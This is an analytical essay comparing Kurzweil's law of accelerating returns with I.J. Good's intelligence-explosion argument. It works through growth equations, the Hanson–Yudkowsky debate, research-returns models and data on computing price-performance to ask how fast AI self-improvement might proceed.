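The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the quantity still grows 99 percent as fast as an exponential would, and at 10 percent it grows 90 percent as fast. So a good exponential fit to past data does not show that the ceiling is far away.

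Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth within a single paradigm, such as one method of building computers, eventually reaches a limit, just as rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food and space. But he thinks an evolutionary process as a whole draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". These are its own growing order, which supplies better tools, and the chaos around it, which supplies new options, such as mutations in biology and human ingenuity in technology. In 2001 he expected the physical limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries, but not during the twenty-first century.

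The history of computing gives this reply some support, since new paradigms took over four times in the twentieth century. Kurzweil also explains why they tend to be ready in time. As a method nears its limits, companies put more money into alternatives, and the next one is often already in use in some small market. But money helps only if a better method exists and is worth what it costs. In air travel, for example, jets replaced propeller planes, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976. Airlines retired it in 2003 with nothing faster to replace it.

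Kurzweil could answer that aircraft are not information technology, unlike most of his other examples of rapid growth, such as memory, gene sequencing and wireless communication. That defense would be reasonable, but it would narrow the law from "all of technology", as he put it in 2001, to technologies that process information or benefit from being made smaller.

Curves of past progress also leave out disasters that nearly happened. Bess points to October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that people may build superintelligent AI within a century, but he thinks it is less likely than enthusiasts suppose. He sees a few fragile victories in the past rather than the steady progress Kurzweil sees.

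### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software that can come only from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or an equivalent that engineers build from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought science had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to accelerate massively to finish by 2045.

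They expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more that needs explaining, and further progress becomes harder. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with bird flight, which cannot be simulated from a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

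Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. The book does contain an answer to Allen's complexity brake. In it, Kurzweil argues that the brain's design is far simpler than its details. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, or 30 to 100 million after compression, while the connections and chemical patterns of an adult brain hold about a hundred million times more. He reasons that the genome therefore cannot specify each connection separately and must instead contain rules that produce the detail, much as a short computer program can draw a whole mountain range. On this view, scientists only need to find the rules.

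This is a good reply to the claim about variation, since much of the variation may not matter to how the brain works. It is less convincing about time, because a short set of rules can still be very hard to discover. Scientists have had the human genome since 2003 and have not learned from it how the brain thinks. Allen and Greaves doubted that understanding would keep up with data, so Kurzweil's figures for scanner resolution and database size measure the wrong thing. AI Impacts concludes that settling the matter would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and a clearer idea of how much that progress matters for software.

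The slow progress of brain science has mattered less than either side expected. Engineers built today's leading AI systems without first working out how the brain works. The systems are closer to an alternative Kurzweil mentioned in 2001, which was to train massively parallel neural networks to understand language and then have them read the world's literature. A complexity brake could still operate within AI research, if each improvement in the systems makes the next one harder to find, but evidence about neurons cannot show whether it does.

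## How Kurzweil quoted Good and fitted his argument into the law

The law of accelerating returns describes progress that people have made. For it to hold until 2045, technology has to keep speeding up after people reach the limit of how fast they can think. Kurzweil says machines will take over the design work, which is Good's idea. He credits Good when he tells the history of the singularity, but does not name him in the passages where he relies most on the idea.

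### One sentence in the history of a word

Kurzweil includes a short history of the word "singularity" in his 2001 essay. He explains its mathematical and physical meanings, quotes von Neumann's remark from the 1950s, mentions Good in one sentence, and then turns to Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and 1993 paper. In the sentence on Good, Kurzweil says that Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" resulting from intelligent machines that design their next generation "without human intervention". He repeats the sentence in his 2005 book, changing only the punctuation.

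The summary is fair, but it replaces Good's ultraintelligent machine with "intelligent machines", which might be only as clever as an average person. Kurzweil later objects that average intelligence would not be enough to start an explosion, but Good's definition already accounts for that.

Good is also an odd figure to find in the history of this word because, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he never used it. In 2005 Kurzweil adds more entries to the list, including his own books of 1989 and 1999 and those of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec reached his conclusion by extrapolating from the progress of robotics, while Vinge reasoned from the arrival of minds greater than human ones. The writers on the list expect similar things for different reasons, but Kurzweil does not group them that way.

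Kurzweil also reads his own law into the first entry, taking von Neumann's description of progress as "ever-accelerating" to mean that it is exponential. But hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects, also accelerates, so von Neumann's wording is no better evidence for exponential growth than for hyperbolic growth.

### Where the epigraph stops

Kurzweil quotes Good at greater length in an epigraph to a section of the 2005 book's first chapter. The section opens with three quotations, from the computer scientist Mark Miller, from Vinge's 1993 paper and from Good's 1965 paper. Kurzweil gives Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his argument for an intelligence explosion in full, and ends the quotation with a period after "the last invention that man need ever make".

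Where Kurzweil ends the quotation, Good's sentence has a comma and continues with the condition that the machine be docile. Kurzweil does not mark the cut with an ellipsis, so a reader who doesn't know the paper has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The cut turns Good's claim about a docile machine into a claim about any ultraintelligent machine.

Kurzweil's epigraph leaves out both the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat observes that people who quote the passage often omit the proviso and almost always omit the opening sentence. Without them, a reader misses Good's hope that the machine would help humanity survive and his worry that it could be dangerous.

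The book does mention the problem of control. Vinge's quotation, directly above Good's, ends with "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and in the fifth chapter Kurzweil himself writes that superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled". But readers would not learn from the epigraph that Good had raised the problem in 1965.

The quotation from Vinge also includes a claim about timing that Good's argument lacks. Vinge expects greater-than-human minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Kurzweil includes the shrinking intervals when he describes the self-improvement loop in his own words, so his version is closer to Vinge's than to Good's.

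### How the loop keeps the curve going

Kurzweil asks whether progress can speed up indefinitely when people can think only so fast. He agrees that people with ordinary brains could not keep up. He imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster, because their brains are mostly nonbiological. One year would be like a millennium for them. They would find ways to become even more intelligent, and once they could think a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

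These figures count only the scientists' speed, since a million hours is about 114 years. The estimate is cautious because it leaves out how many scientists there are and their greater intelligence, but it is also generous because it assumes that all scientific work goes as fast as thought. An experiment that needs a year for cells to grow or metal to corrode would still take a year.

The scientists are in a self-improvement loop because they use their intelligence to increase it. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil follows the same example directly with "This, then, is the Singularity" and turns to Good only afterwards. But his scientists are people who have rebuilt their own minds, whereas Good imagined machines that far surpass human intelligence.

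Kurzweil connects the loop to his law in a list of principles in his 2005 book. He expects machines to be able to read and change their own source code, and to improve themselves in a feedback cycle that unaided people cannot follow. He expects this cycle to keep getting faster, which he says is "exactly what is predicted by the formula" for the continued acceleration of paradigm shifts. Some critics had objected that the acceleration must stop when it becomes too fast for people, and he replies that nonbiological intelligence will allow it to continue.

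Kurzweil reverses the order of Good's argument. Good has the explosion start when machines begin designing better machines, and the history of technology before the first ultraintelligent machine plays no part in his argument. Kurzweil holds that the acceleration has already been going on for billions of years, and that machines designing machines keep it going when people become too slow.

Kurzweil sees no break when machines begin to design better machines, because he thinks all of evolution works this way. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the previous epoch's ways of processing information to create new ones. Physics and chemistry led to DNA, DNA led to brains, and brains led to technology. In the fifth epoch technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth intelligence spreads through the universe.

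Kurzweil ends the chapter with an imaginary conversation in which Charles Darwin puts forward Good's argument. Darwin suggests that machines more intelligent than people should be able to design their own next generation. Molly, a character from 2004, answers that people already use machines to design machines. Darwin replies that humans still guide the design, and that machines at human level could do it without them. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine breaker, calls this a precarious runaway phenomenon, and Darwin answers, "Basically, that's what evolution is."

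Molly and Darwin disagree about an important difference between design software and a machine that also decides what to build. Design software makes an engineer faster, but the engineer still has to make those decisions, so a human brain partly limits the project's pace. If the machine makes them too, that limit disappears. Kurzweil needs it to disappear, because otherwise his critics are right that acceleration must stop. But then the self-improvement loop is more than another case of better tools, and the historical record, which comes entirely from the period when the limit held, is weak evidence about what happens without it.

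"Exactly" is also too strong. In the formula, the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years. Counting from 2000, the rate would be about 23 times as high in 2045 and 1,000 times as high in about 2100. It would not reach a century of progress per hour until almost 2200. In 2001 Kurzweil added that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would bring these dates forward, but he gave no figure for this in that passage. The formula predicts faster change but not that machines will redesign themselves, and it would fit equally well if people found some other way to keep up the pace.

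### "Runaway AI"

Kurzweil discusses the loop most directly in the fifth chapter of the 2005 book, in a short passage headed "Runaway AI". He has just explained why machines that reach human level will not stay there. Kurzweil lists several advantages:

- Machines can copy knowledge to one another, while people have to teach it slowly through language.
- They can pool their computing power and memory.
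- They remember billions of facts exactly.
- They can always work at their best, and one machine can combine skills that no single person has time to master.

Kurzweil concludes that a machine that matches human intelligence will "necessarily soar past it" and then keep improving at a double exponential rate. None of these advantages requires a machine to redesign itself, so, like Chalmers's extendible methods, they can take AI beyond human level even if the self-improvement loop never starts.

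In "Runaway AI", Kurzweil then adds a loop of self-improvement. He argues that one strong AI, his term for AI that exceeds human intelligence, quickly leads to many. These study and improve their own design, producing a more intelligent AI that does the same. Each cycle takes less time than the one before, "as is the nature of technological evolution". On his account, the runaway begins as soon as strong AI exists.

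Kurzweil explains the shrinking cycles by the law of accelerating returns, which fills a gap in Good's argument but makes the reasoning circular. In the first chapter, he argues that the law can continue because machines will improve themselves faster and faster. In the fifth, he argues that they will do so because, under the law, evolutionary processes accelerate. One of these claims needs independent support. Faster hardware could provide some, since a machine that thinks twice as fast can finish the same design work in half the time. But the next design may be harder than the last, in which case the cycles need not get shorter.

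The passage does not mention Good. In a note to it, Kurzweil credits the idea of runaway AI to the philosopher Max More, who describes machines that people at first harness for their own benefit but that soon leave people behind. Kurzweil also quotes the Australian writer Damien Broderick on a "seed AI". Broderick thinks such a program could run very slowly on a limited computer, but as long as it could improve itself, it could at some point do so "convulsively" and design better hardware.

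### A hundred people from a shopping mall

Kurzweil calls his view "only slightly different". He accepts the logic of runaway AI but disputes the timing, because he thinks human-level intelligence is not enough to set it off.

He asks the reader to imagine giving a hundred people from a shopping mall the task of improving human intelligence. They are reasonably well educated, but they would not get far, even with a full description of how human intelligence works. They would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Making them think faster and remember more would not immediately solve the problem.

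He then replaces them with a hundred scientists and engineers who have the right training. This group could improve a design it had access to. If a machine could do the work of a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, all thinking much faster than biological humans, a rapid acceleration would eventually follow.

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange written messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which, in about 2029. He says passing is comparable to matching an average educated person, so the first machine to pass will be more like the shoppers than the engineers. It will still have to master the necessary skills and combine them with the necessary knowledge. He therefore predicts an "era of consolidation" after 2029, in which machine intelligence gains rapidly, and puts the billionfold expansion of human intelligence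 in the mid-2040s.

The example is a good argument against the view that human-level AI must immediately cause an intelligence explosion, because improving an AI takes particular skills that most people lack. But it does not count against Good, because his ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than the best engineers at designing machines, and so is past the stage that Kurzweil describes. A Turing test is a poor way to check whether a machine meets that definition, since a machine could pass it without being able to design a computer chip, or fail it despite designing excellent ones.

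The example is more relevant to Good's 1959 version, in which the first machine only has to be "good enough" at design. Good could agree with Kurzweil there too. Only the engineers, not the shoppers, are good enough, so the explosion starts with a machine that can design as well as the engineers.

Some of the disagreement comes from Kurzweil's use of "strong AI". He defines it as AI that exceeds human intelligence and expects it in about 2029, but he gives the same date for a machine comparable to an average educated person. The comparison with shoppers does not apply to a machine that exceeds human intelligence, and the runaway argument does not yet apply to one that is only comparable to an average educated person.

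### Why the consolidation lasts until the 2040s

A delay between human-level AI and an explosion is plausible, but Kurzweil's shopping mall example does not explain why it would last about sixteen years. He refers back to the hardware calculation in his third chapter for the end of the period, so the length of the consolidation is the gap between two separate forecasts. He does not estimate how long a machine would need to learn engineering, or how many rounds of redesign would follow.

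Kurzweil's list of machine advantages suggests that the learning could be quick. A hundred shoppers would each need years of study to become engineers, but once one machine had learned engineering, it could copy the skill to all the others. In the imaginary conversation, he also says that a brain-like machine built from 2004 circuits would think at least a million times faster than a person. At that speed, ten years of study would take about five minutes.

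The five-minute figure should not be taken as a forecast. The factor of a million comes from comparing the speeds of electronic circuits and neurons, and a machine without enough circuits to run a whole brain at once would be much slower. Skilled engineers also learn from building things and watching them fail, which takes time outside the computer. These are better reasons to expect a delay than the shopping mall, but Kurzweil does not use them in this passage, and they could produce a delay of two years as easily as one of sixteen.

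Kurzweil accepts Good's loop as part of the future, but he leaves it out of the calculation that gives 2045 as well. That date requires extra acceleration, which he attributes to growing investment, although machines that design better chips could supply it.

### What changed by 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps both dates, 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. The introduction and first chapter describe the route between them without mentioning Good or a hard takeoff. He does expect "self-improving AI" in the 2030s, but he says that it and nanotechnology will together unite people with their machines.

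Kurzweil's account of the law has moved closer to a self-improvement loop. He now says that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each improvement helps to design the next stage in "their own evolution". This could describe either engineers using better software or machines designing their successors.

Kurzweil's view of the Turing test has changed more. In 2005 he compared the first machine that would pass the test with people from a shopping mall. He now writes that a machine will have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since anyone who could solve every math problem instantly would obviously not be human. At that level, he says, AI will go "far beyond the best humans in most fields".

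If the 2024 description is right, Kurzweil's shopping mall example no longer explains the delay. A machine far better than the best people in most fields is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, which requires it to surpass them in all fields, but it may well be able to design better machines. Whether the loop could start in 2029 would then depend on whether AI design is one of the fields in which the machine surpasses people.

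Kurzweil fills the years after 2029 with a different task, connecting human brains to computers. He expects people to link the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and to have expanded their minds millions of times over by 2045. This gives a clearer reason for a sixteen-year wait, since brain interfaces require surgery or nanotechnology and people have to be willing to use them. It explains why people would need until 2045 to catch up with the machines, but not why the machines' own progress would be delayed.

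## Why the two mechanisms imply different speeds

Kurzweil expects machines to take over the design of machines, but he projects the same curve of progress before and after they do. Whether a self-improvement loop would change that curve depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Kurzweil put his view into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Good wrote no equations for his own argument, so later writers have supplied them.

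### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's model follows two quantities over time, t. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and V is computing power, measured as price-performance. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which W grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Replacing V with c₁W gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years, and the doubling time stays constant.

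In Kurzweil's data the doubling time shrinks. He therefore adds N, the resources that society spends on computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. This makes W double exponential.

In the model, spending N grows at the fixed rate c₄, regardless of any advance in computers or knowledge. But when Kurzweil explains the process in words, he describes a feedback loop in which better computers attract more spending. If spending were proportional to computing power, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date. Even a weak response, such as a 10 percent rise in spending each time computing power doubled, would eventually have this effect.

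Spending on computers, N, cannot exceed the world's income, so it could not keep rising with computing power forever. That is a fair reason to treat N separately from computing power. Still, Kurzweil's curve stays finite partly because he makes N grow on a fixed schedule, even though his own explanation involves feedback between spending and computing power.

### The infinite case

Kurzweil also works out what happens when knowledge speeds up its own growth more strongly:

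dW/dt = W^a

The returns exponent, a, measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the gain of more. The growth rate of W is W^(a−1). If a is 1, the growth rate is constant and W grows exponentially. If a is below 1, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If a is above 1, the growth rate rises with knowledge, and the formula makes W infinite at a finite date. Starting from W = 1, this happens at t = 1 if a is 2, and at t = 10 if a is 1.1.

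Kurzweil sets this case aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem finite, and because, he says, past trends match a double exponential.

Because resources are finite, growth must stop following a hyperbolic curve before the date at which the curve reaches infinity, but not necessarily early. Exponential curves also eventually outgrow any finite supply, and Kurzweil does not reject them for that reason.

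Kurzweil's data do not clearly favor a double exponential over a hyperbolic curve either. In a double exponential, the growth rate doubles at regular intervals, and his doubling times of three years, then two, then one roughly fit that pattern. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time falls linearly to zero. A straight line through the same three figures, each placed at the middle of its period, fits nearly as well and reaches zero in about 2035.

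Kurzweil also derives the double exponential without N, by adding a network effect. He assumes that a network of n users is worth about n × log(n) in total, which gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, and the solution is a double exponential. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put the value of a network at n². Kurzweil calls that an overstatement, because the Internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. He is probably right about the Internet, but Metcalfe's n² would give the equation a W² term, and W would again become infinite.

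To see how much the shape matters, compare three curves that start at the same level and with the same growth rate:

| Time t | Exponential, e^(1+t) | Double exponential, exp(e^t) | Hyperbolic, e/(1−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 27.2 |
| 0.99 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 271.8 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 15.2 | infinite |
| 2 | 20.1 | 1,618 | no value |

Halfway to the date when the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite, it is only about 5 percent above the double exponential, so somebody with slightly noisy data up to that point could not tell the two apart. Soon afterwards, the gap between them becomes very large.

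### Chip designers who run on their own chips

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates Good's loop with a simple calculation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He starts with human engineers who double the speed of computers every 18 months, then supposes that the engineers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. Their first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work takes 9 calendar months, and the 18 months after that takes 4.5. All the doublings together take 36 months, at which point the speed is infinite.

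The 36-month figure depends on the engineers moving to faster chips only after each full doubling. If they upgraded continuously, computer speed would follow the W² equation that Kurzweil set aside, and the formula would reach infinity in about 26 months.

Yudkowsky had used the example before, in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He says there that it is not "the tiniest bit realistic", because robots, factories and customers would all have to speed up along with the engineers. The example also makes the engineers faster but not smarter, and he thinks better-designed minds would matter more than faster ones.

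Yudkowsky proposed a useful test for telling a self-improvement loop from ordinary progress with better tools: it measures how much the work speeds up when only the computers improve. He was answering a commenter who argued that Moore's law must already be a loop, since engineers design chips on computers. If Intel's engineers were given computers from ten years in the future, sealed to prevent copying, he guessed that chips would double in 17 months instead of 18. But if the engineers were programs, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

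The loop also shortens delays. A problem that would hold up human engineers for ten years would hold up engineers running 64 times as fast for about eight weeks, if solving it required only thought and equipment that had sped up by the same factor.

The example so far assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Historically, according to Yudkowsky, Intel needed exponentially more researcher-hours and money to keep its chips improving. Part of the steady pace of Moore's law therefore came from a growing workforce. If each doubling takes more work than the one before, the loop behaves very differently:

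| Work per doubling, compared with the one before | Months for the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 3 years | 36 months |
| 1.5 times | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 5.7 years | 72 months |
| 2 times | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 15 years | no end |
| 3 times | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 170 years | no end |

In every row, machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Ten doublings make them about a thousand times as fast, and this takes either three years or 170 years. Good's argument therefore doesn't determine a speed unless we also specify how quickly the work gets harder.

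### When software improves itself

Recent writers mostly ask this question about AI software, because programs can improve without new factories. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing, and let S be the research effort that goes into improving it. In a standard equation from the economics of research, A grows at this rate:

S^λ × A^(−β)

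The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as the software gets better.

While people do the research, S depends on how many researchers companies hire. If their number grows exponentially and β is above zero, software efficiency settles into ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil's model has no β, so it gives double exponential growth under the same conditions. Its second exponential depends on the assumption that improvements do not get harder to find, or that better tools fully make up for the added difficulty.

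Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so S rises in proportion to A. With units that make S equal to A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), and

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

This is Kurzweil's power law again, with a = 1 + λ − β. So a is greater than 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when λ/β > 1. Researchers call this ratio r, the research returns. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once, as long as research effort has been growing steadily.

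In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the condition without equations. If doubling the input more than doubles the output, the next doubling can draw on more than twice as much research and will take less time. The same measure applies to the chip designers, whose long-run r is about 1.7 if each doubling takes 1.5 times the work of the one before, 1 if it takes twice the work, and about 0.6 if it takes three times the work.

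An r above 1 makes growth hyperbolic, but the acceleration can be gradual. If λ is 1 and r is 1.05, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. The software would become about two million times as efficient before its doubling time fell by half. With an r of 2, the doubling time would halve after just two doublings.

Growth can also be very fast without accelerating. Davidson and colleagues point out that progress might jump to a much higher speed when AI replaces human researchers and then stay there, which they would still count as an intelligence explosion.

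The speed of growth depends on the length of each cycle as much as on the returns. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same multiplier, the reaction would still have been exponential, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

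AI research has delays of this kind too. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Introducing a new chip technology in factories and producing enough of the chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The hyperbolic formula requires these delays to shrink to nothing. An intelligence explosion might shorten them, but it could not eliminate them.

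They also estimate that software improvements alone could increase the effective computing power available to AI by about 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings, before it reached physical limits. Growth could be hyperbolic for most of that range and then level off, so Kurzweil's objection to infinity does not rule out a hyperbolic period.

### Continuing a curve after its makers change

Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil in 2001 about a graph that continued Moore's law to the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a brain. He asked why progress would keep to the pace of human engineers once far more powerful minds existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that the problems might get harder as fast as the machines got better at solving them.

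Yudkowsky thinks Kurzweil's extrapolation treats the curve as more basic than the engineers who produced it. All the measurements come from a time when chips were designed by human brains, which never got faster. He doubts that minds running a million times as fast would still need 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

He compares this with the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had measured a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and in the 1970s Robert Lucas pointed out that the trade-off changed once the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers adjusted their expectations. Forecasting the effects of such a change requires a model of how people respond to it. For Moore's law, that means modeling how hard chips are to improve and how fast the designers work.

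Yudkowsky allows that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since. But Kurzweil makes a similar claim in his 2001 essay, where he says his model already accounts for technology's growing power to help create its own next generation.

Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = c₂V already includes, in one sense, the loop in which machines improve machines, because it makes the growth of knowledge (W) depend only on computing power (V) and leaves people out. But this describes the twentieth century poorly, since a computer twice as fast did not make engineers learn twice as fast. Fitting the equation to Kurzweil's data therefore cannot show how strong the loop will be when machines do the work.

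Plain exponential growth would continue at the old pace only if each doubling became harder exactly as fast as the designers improved, as in the third row of the chip table. Kurzweil's double exponential allows some acceleration, but it would also require a particular balance between the growing difficulty and the designers' improvement. Such a balance might occur, but the law of accelerating returns gives no reason to expect it.

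Yudkowsky admits that his objection supports the claim that progress should speed up, but not a particular doubling time. The objection also applies best to work that consists mainly of thinking.

Hanson's main criticism is that nobody has measured quantities such as the difficulty of the next improvement. He prefers ideas that have already proved useful on familiar cases, and he bases his forecasts on the long record of growth. He counts about four past transitions to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing, he expects that another would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to a month.

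This forecast is gradual only in that growth spreads through the whole economy and no single project leaps ahead. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree most about where the growth would happen. Hanson saw less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

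Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools never made it much more productive than other teams, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

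Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools did little to speed up the people who made them. This is a good answer for machines that replace the researchers. But it does not show that one project could find all the small insights by itself, and on that point Engelbart's experience still supports Hanson.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about which improvements matter. Hanson mainly pictures software copies of human brains, which companies could run in huge numbers. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the larger gains from faster, bigger and better-designed minds. Hanson answers that he left these gains out of a model to keep it simple, not because he considers them negligible.

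Another weakness of historical comparisons is that the answer depends on which history is used. Kurzweil extends a century of computing, while Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, and they get different answers. Hanson himself estimated a 25 to 50% chance that his series of transitions would not continue roughly as before.

### World output as a hyperbolic trend

Trend extrapolation does not have to predict slower growth than a self-improvement loop. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a curve to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. The basic equation is

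dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is output and s and B are constants. This has the same form as dW/dt = W^a, with a = 1 + B. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time output doubles. His full model adds random shocks, such as epidemics, and allows for a steady gain or loss. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, although it says nothing about AI.

Roodman's date is only two years after Kurzweil's singularity, but the two have little to do with each other. Kurzweil bases his on a threshold for computing power, while Roodman's is the point at which a formula for the whole economy gives infinite output. Roodman does not expect that to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent steady growth suggests, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse.

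Similar forecasts have failed before. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they apparently chose as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Output since 1990 has also grown more slowly than Roodman's own model predicts from earlier data.

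*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* makes a related criticism of *The Singularity Is Near*. It finds that the pace of global evolution follows a curve that goes to infinity at about 2029, and it faults Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential. That criticism is fair for his graph of milestones but not for his computing data. The 2029 date deserves little weight if it comes from similar lists of events, because such lists tend to put the date near the present.

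Roodman's equations also show that steady exponential growth is hard to explain. In standard economic models, output pays for more of the things that produce it, such as machines and technology. If all of these respond to output, Roodman finds that growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Economists get steady growth by assuming that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate from outside the model, as N does in Kurzweil's equations.

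Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the steady growth of the richest countries to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer people began having fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra inventors. If machines could do the inventing, extra output could again produce more inventors.

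## Whether the evidence shows a continuing trend or a self-improvement loop

Machines have begun to do some of the inventing in AI research, so we can check whether progress has changed as machines take over more of the work.

### What each view predicts

If Kurzweil's law is right, the computing power that a dollar buys should follow a smooth curve even when engineers change methods, and the curve should bend upward slowly as the industry attracts more money. The curve should look the same whether people or machines do the design work. If Good's self-improvement loop is running, the pace of progress should depend on how much of the design work machines do and how well they do it. Progress should speed up as machines take over, even if nobody spends more.

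A self-improvement loop would be hard to see at first. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time, and AI learns to do it instantly. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the researcher finishes projects at most twice as fast. That limit disappears only when machines can do nearly all of the work. Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine, so measurements from the mid-2020s can show at most a partial loop.

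### Computing power per dollar since 2005

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. His chart ends in 2023, so that is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is also the doubling time he now gives. If computing power per dollar had doubled every year, as he estimated in 2005, it would have increased about 262,000 times. Growth remained exponential, but the total gain was smaller than his estimate implied by a factor of about 23.

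The upward bend also seems to have disappeared. Kurzweil's curve, fitted to 49 machines, had a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, which would have fallen to 11 months by 2023 if the curve had continued. The older chart shows well-known machines, while the newer one shows the best machine available at each date, so the difference between 14 months and the newer chart's 16 may mean little, but a steady fall to 11 months should have been visible.

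The date of Kurzweil's singularity depends on how quickly price-performance doubles. His calculation requires about 30 doublings between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At 16 months each, they would take 40 years and end in about 2072.

An independent comparison gives a similar or slightly slower pace. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test falls 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of computing. These estimates imply that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every 20 months. Because the ratio is rounded, it cannot show whether 16 or 20 months is more accurate, but it does not support yearly doubling.

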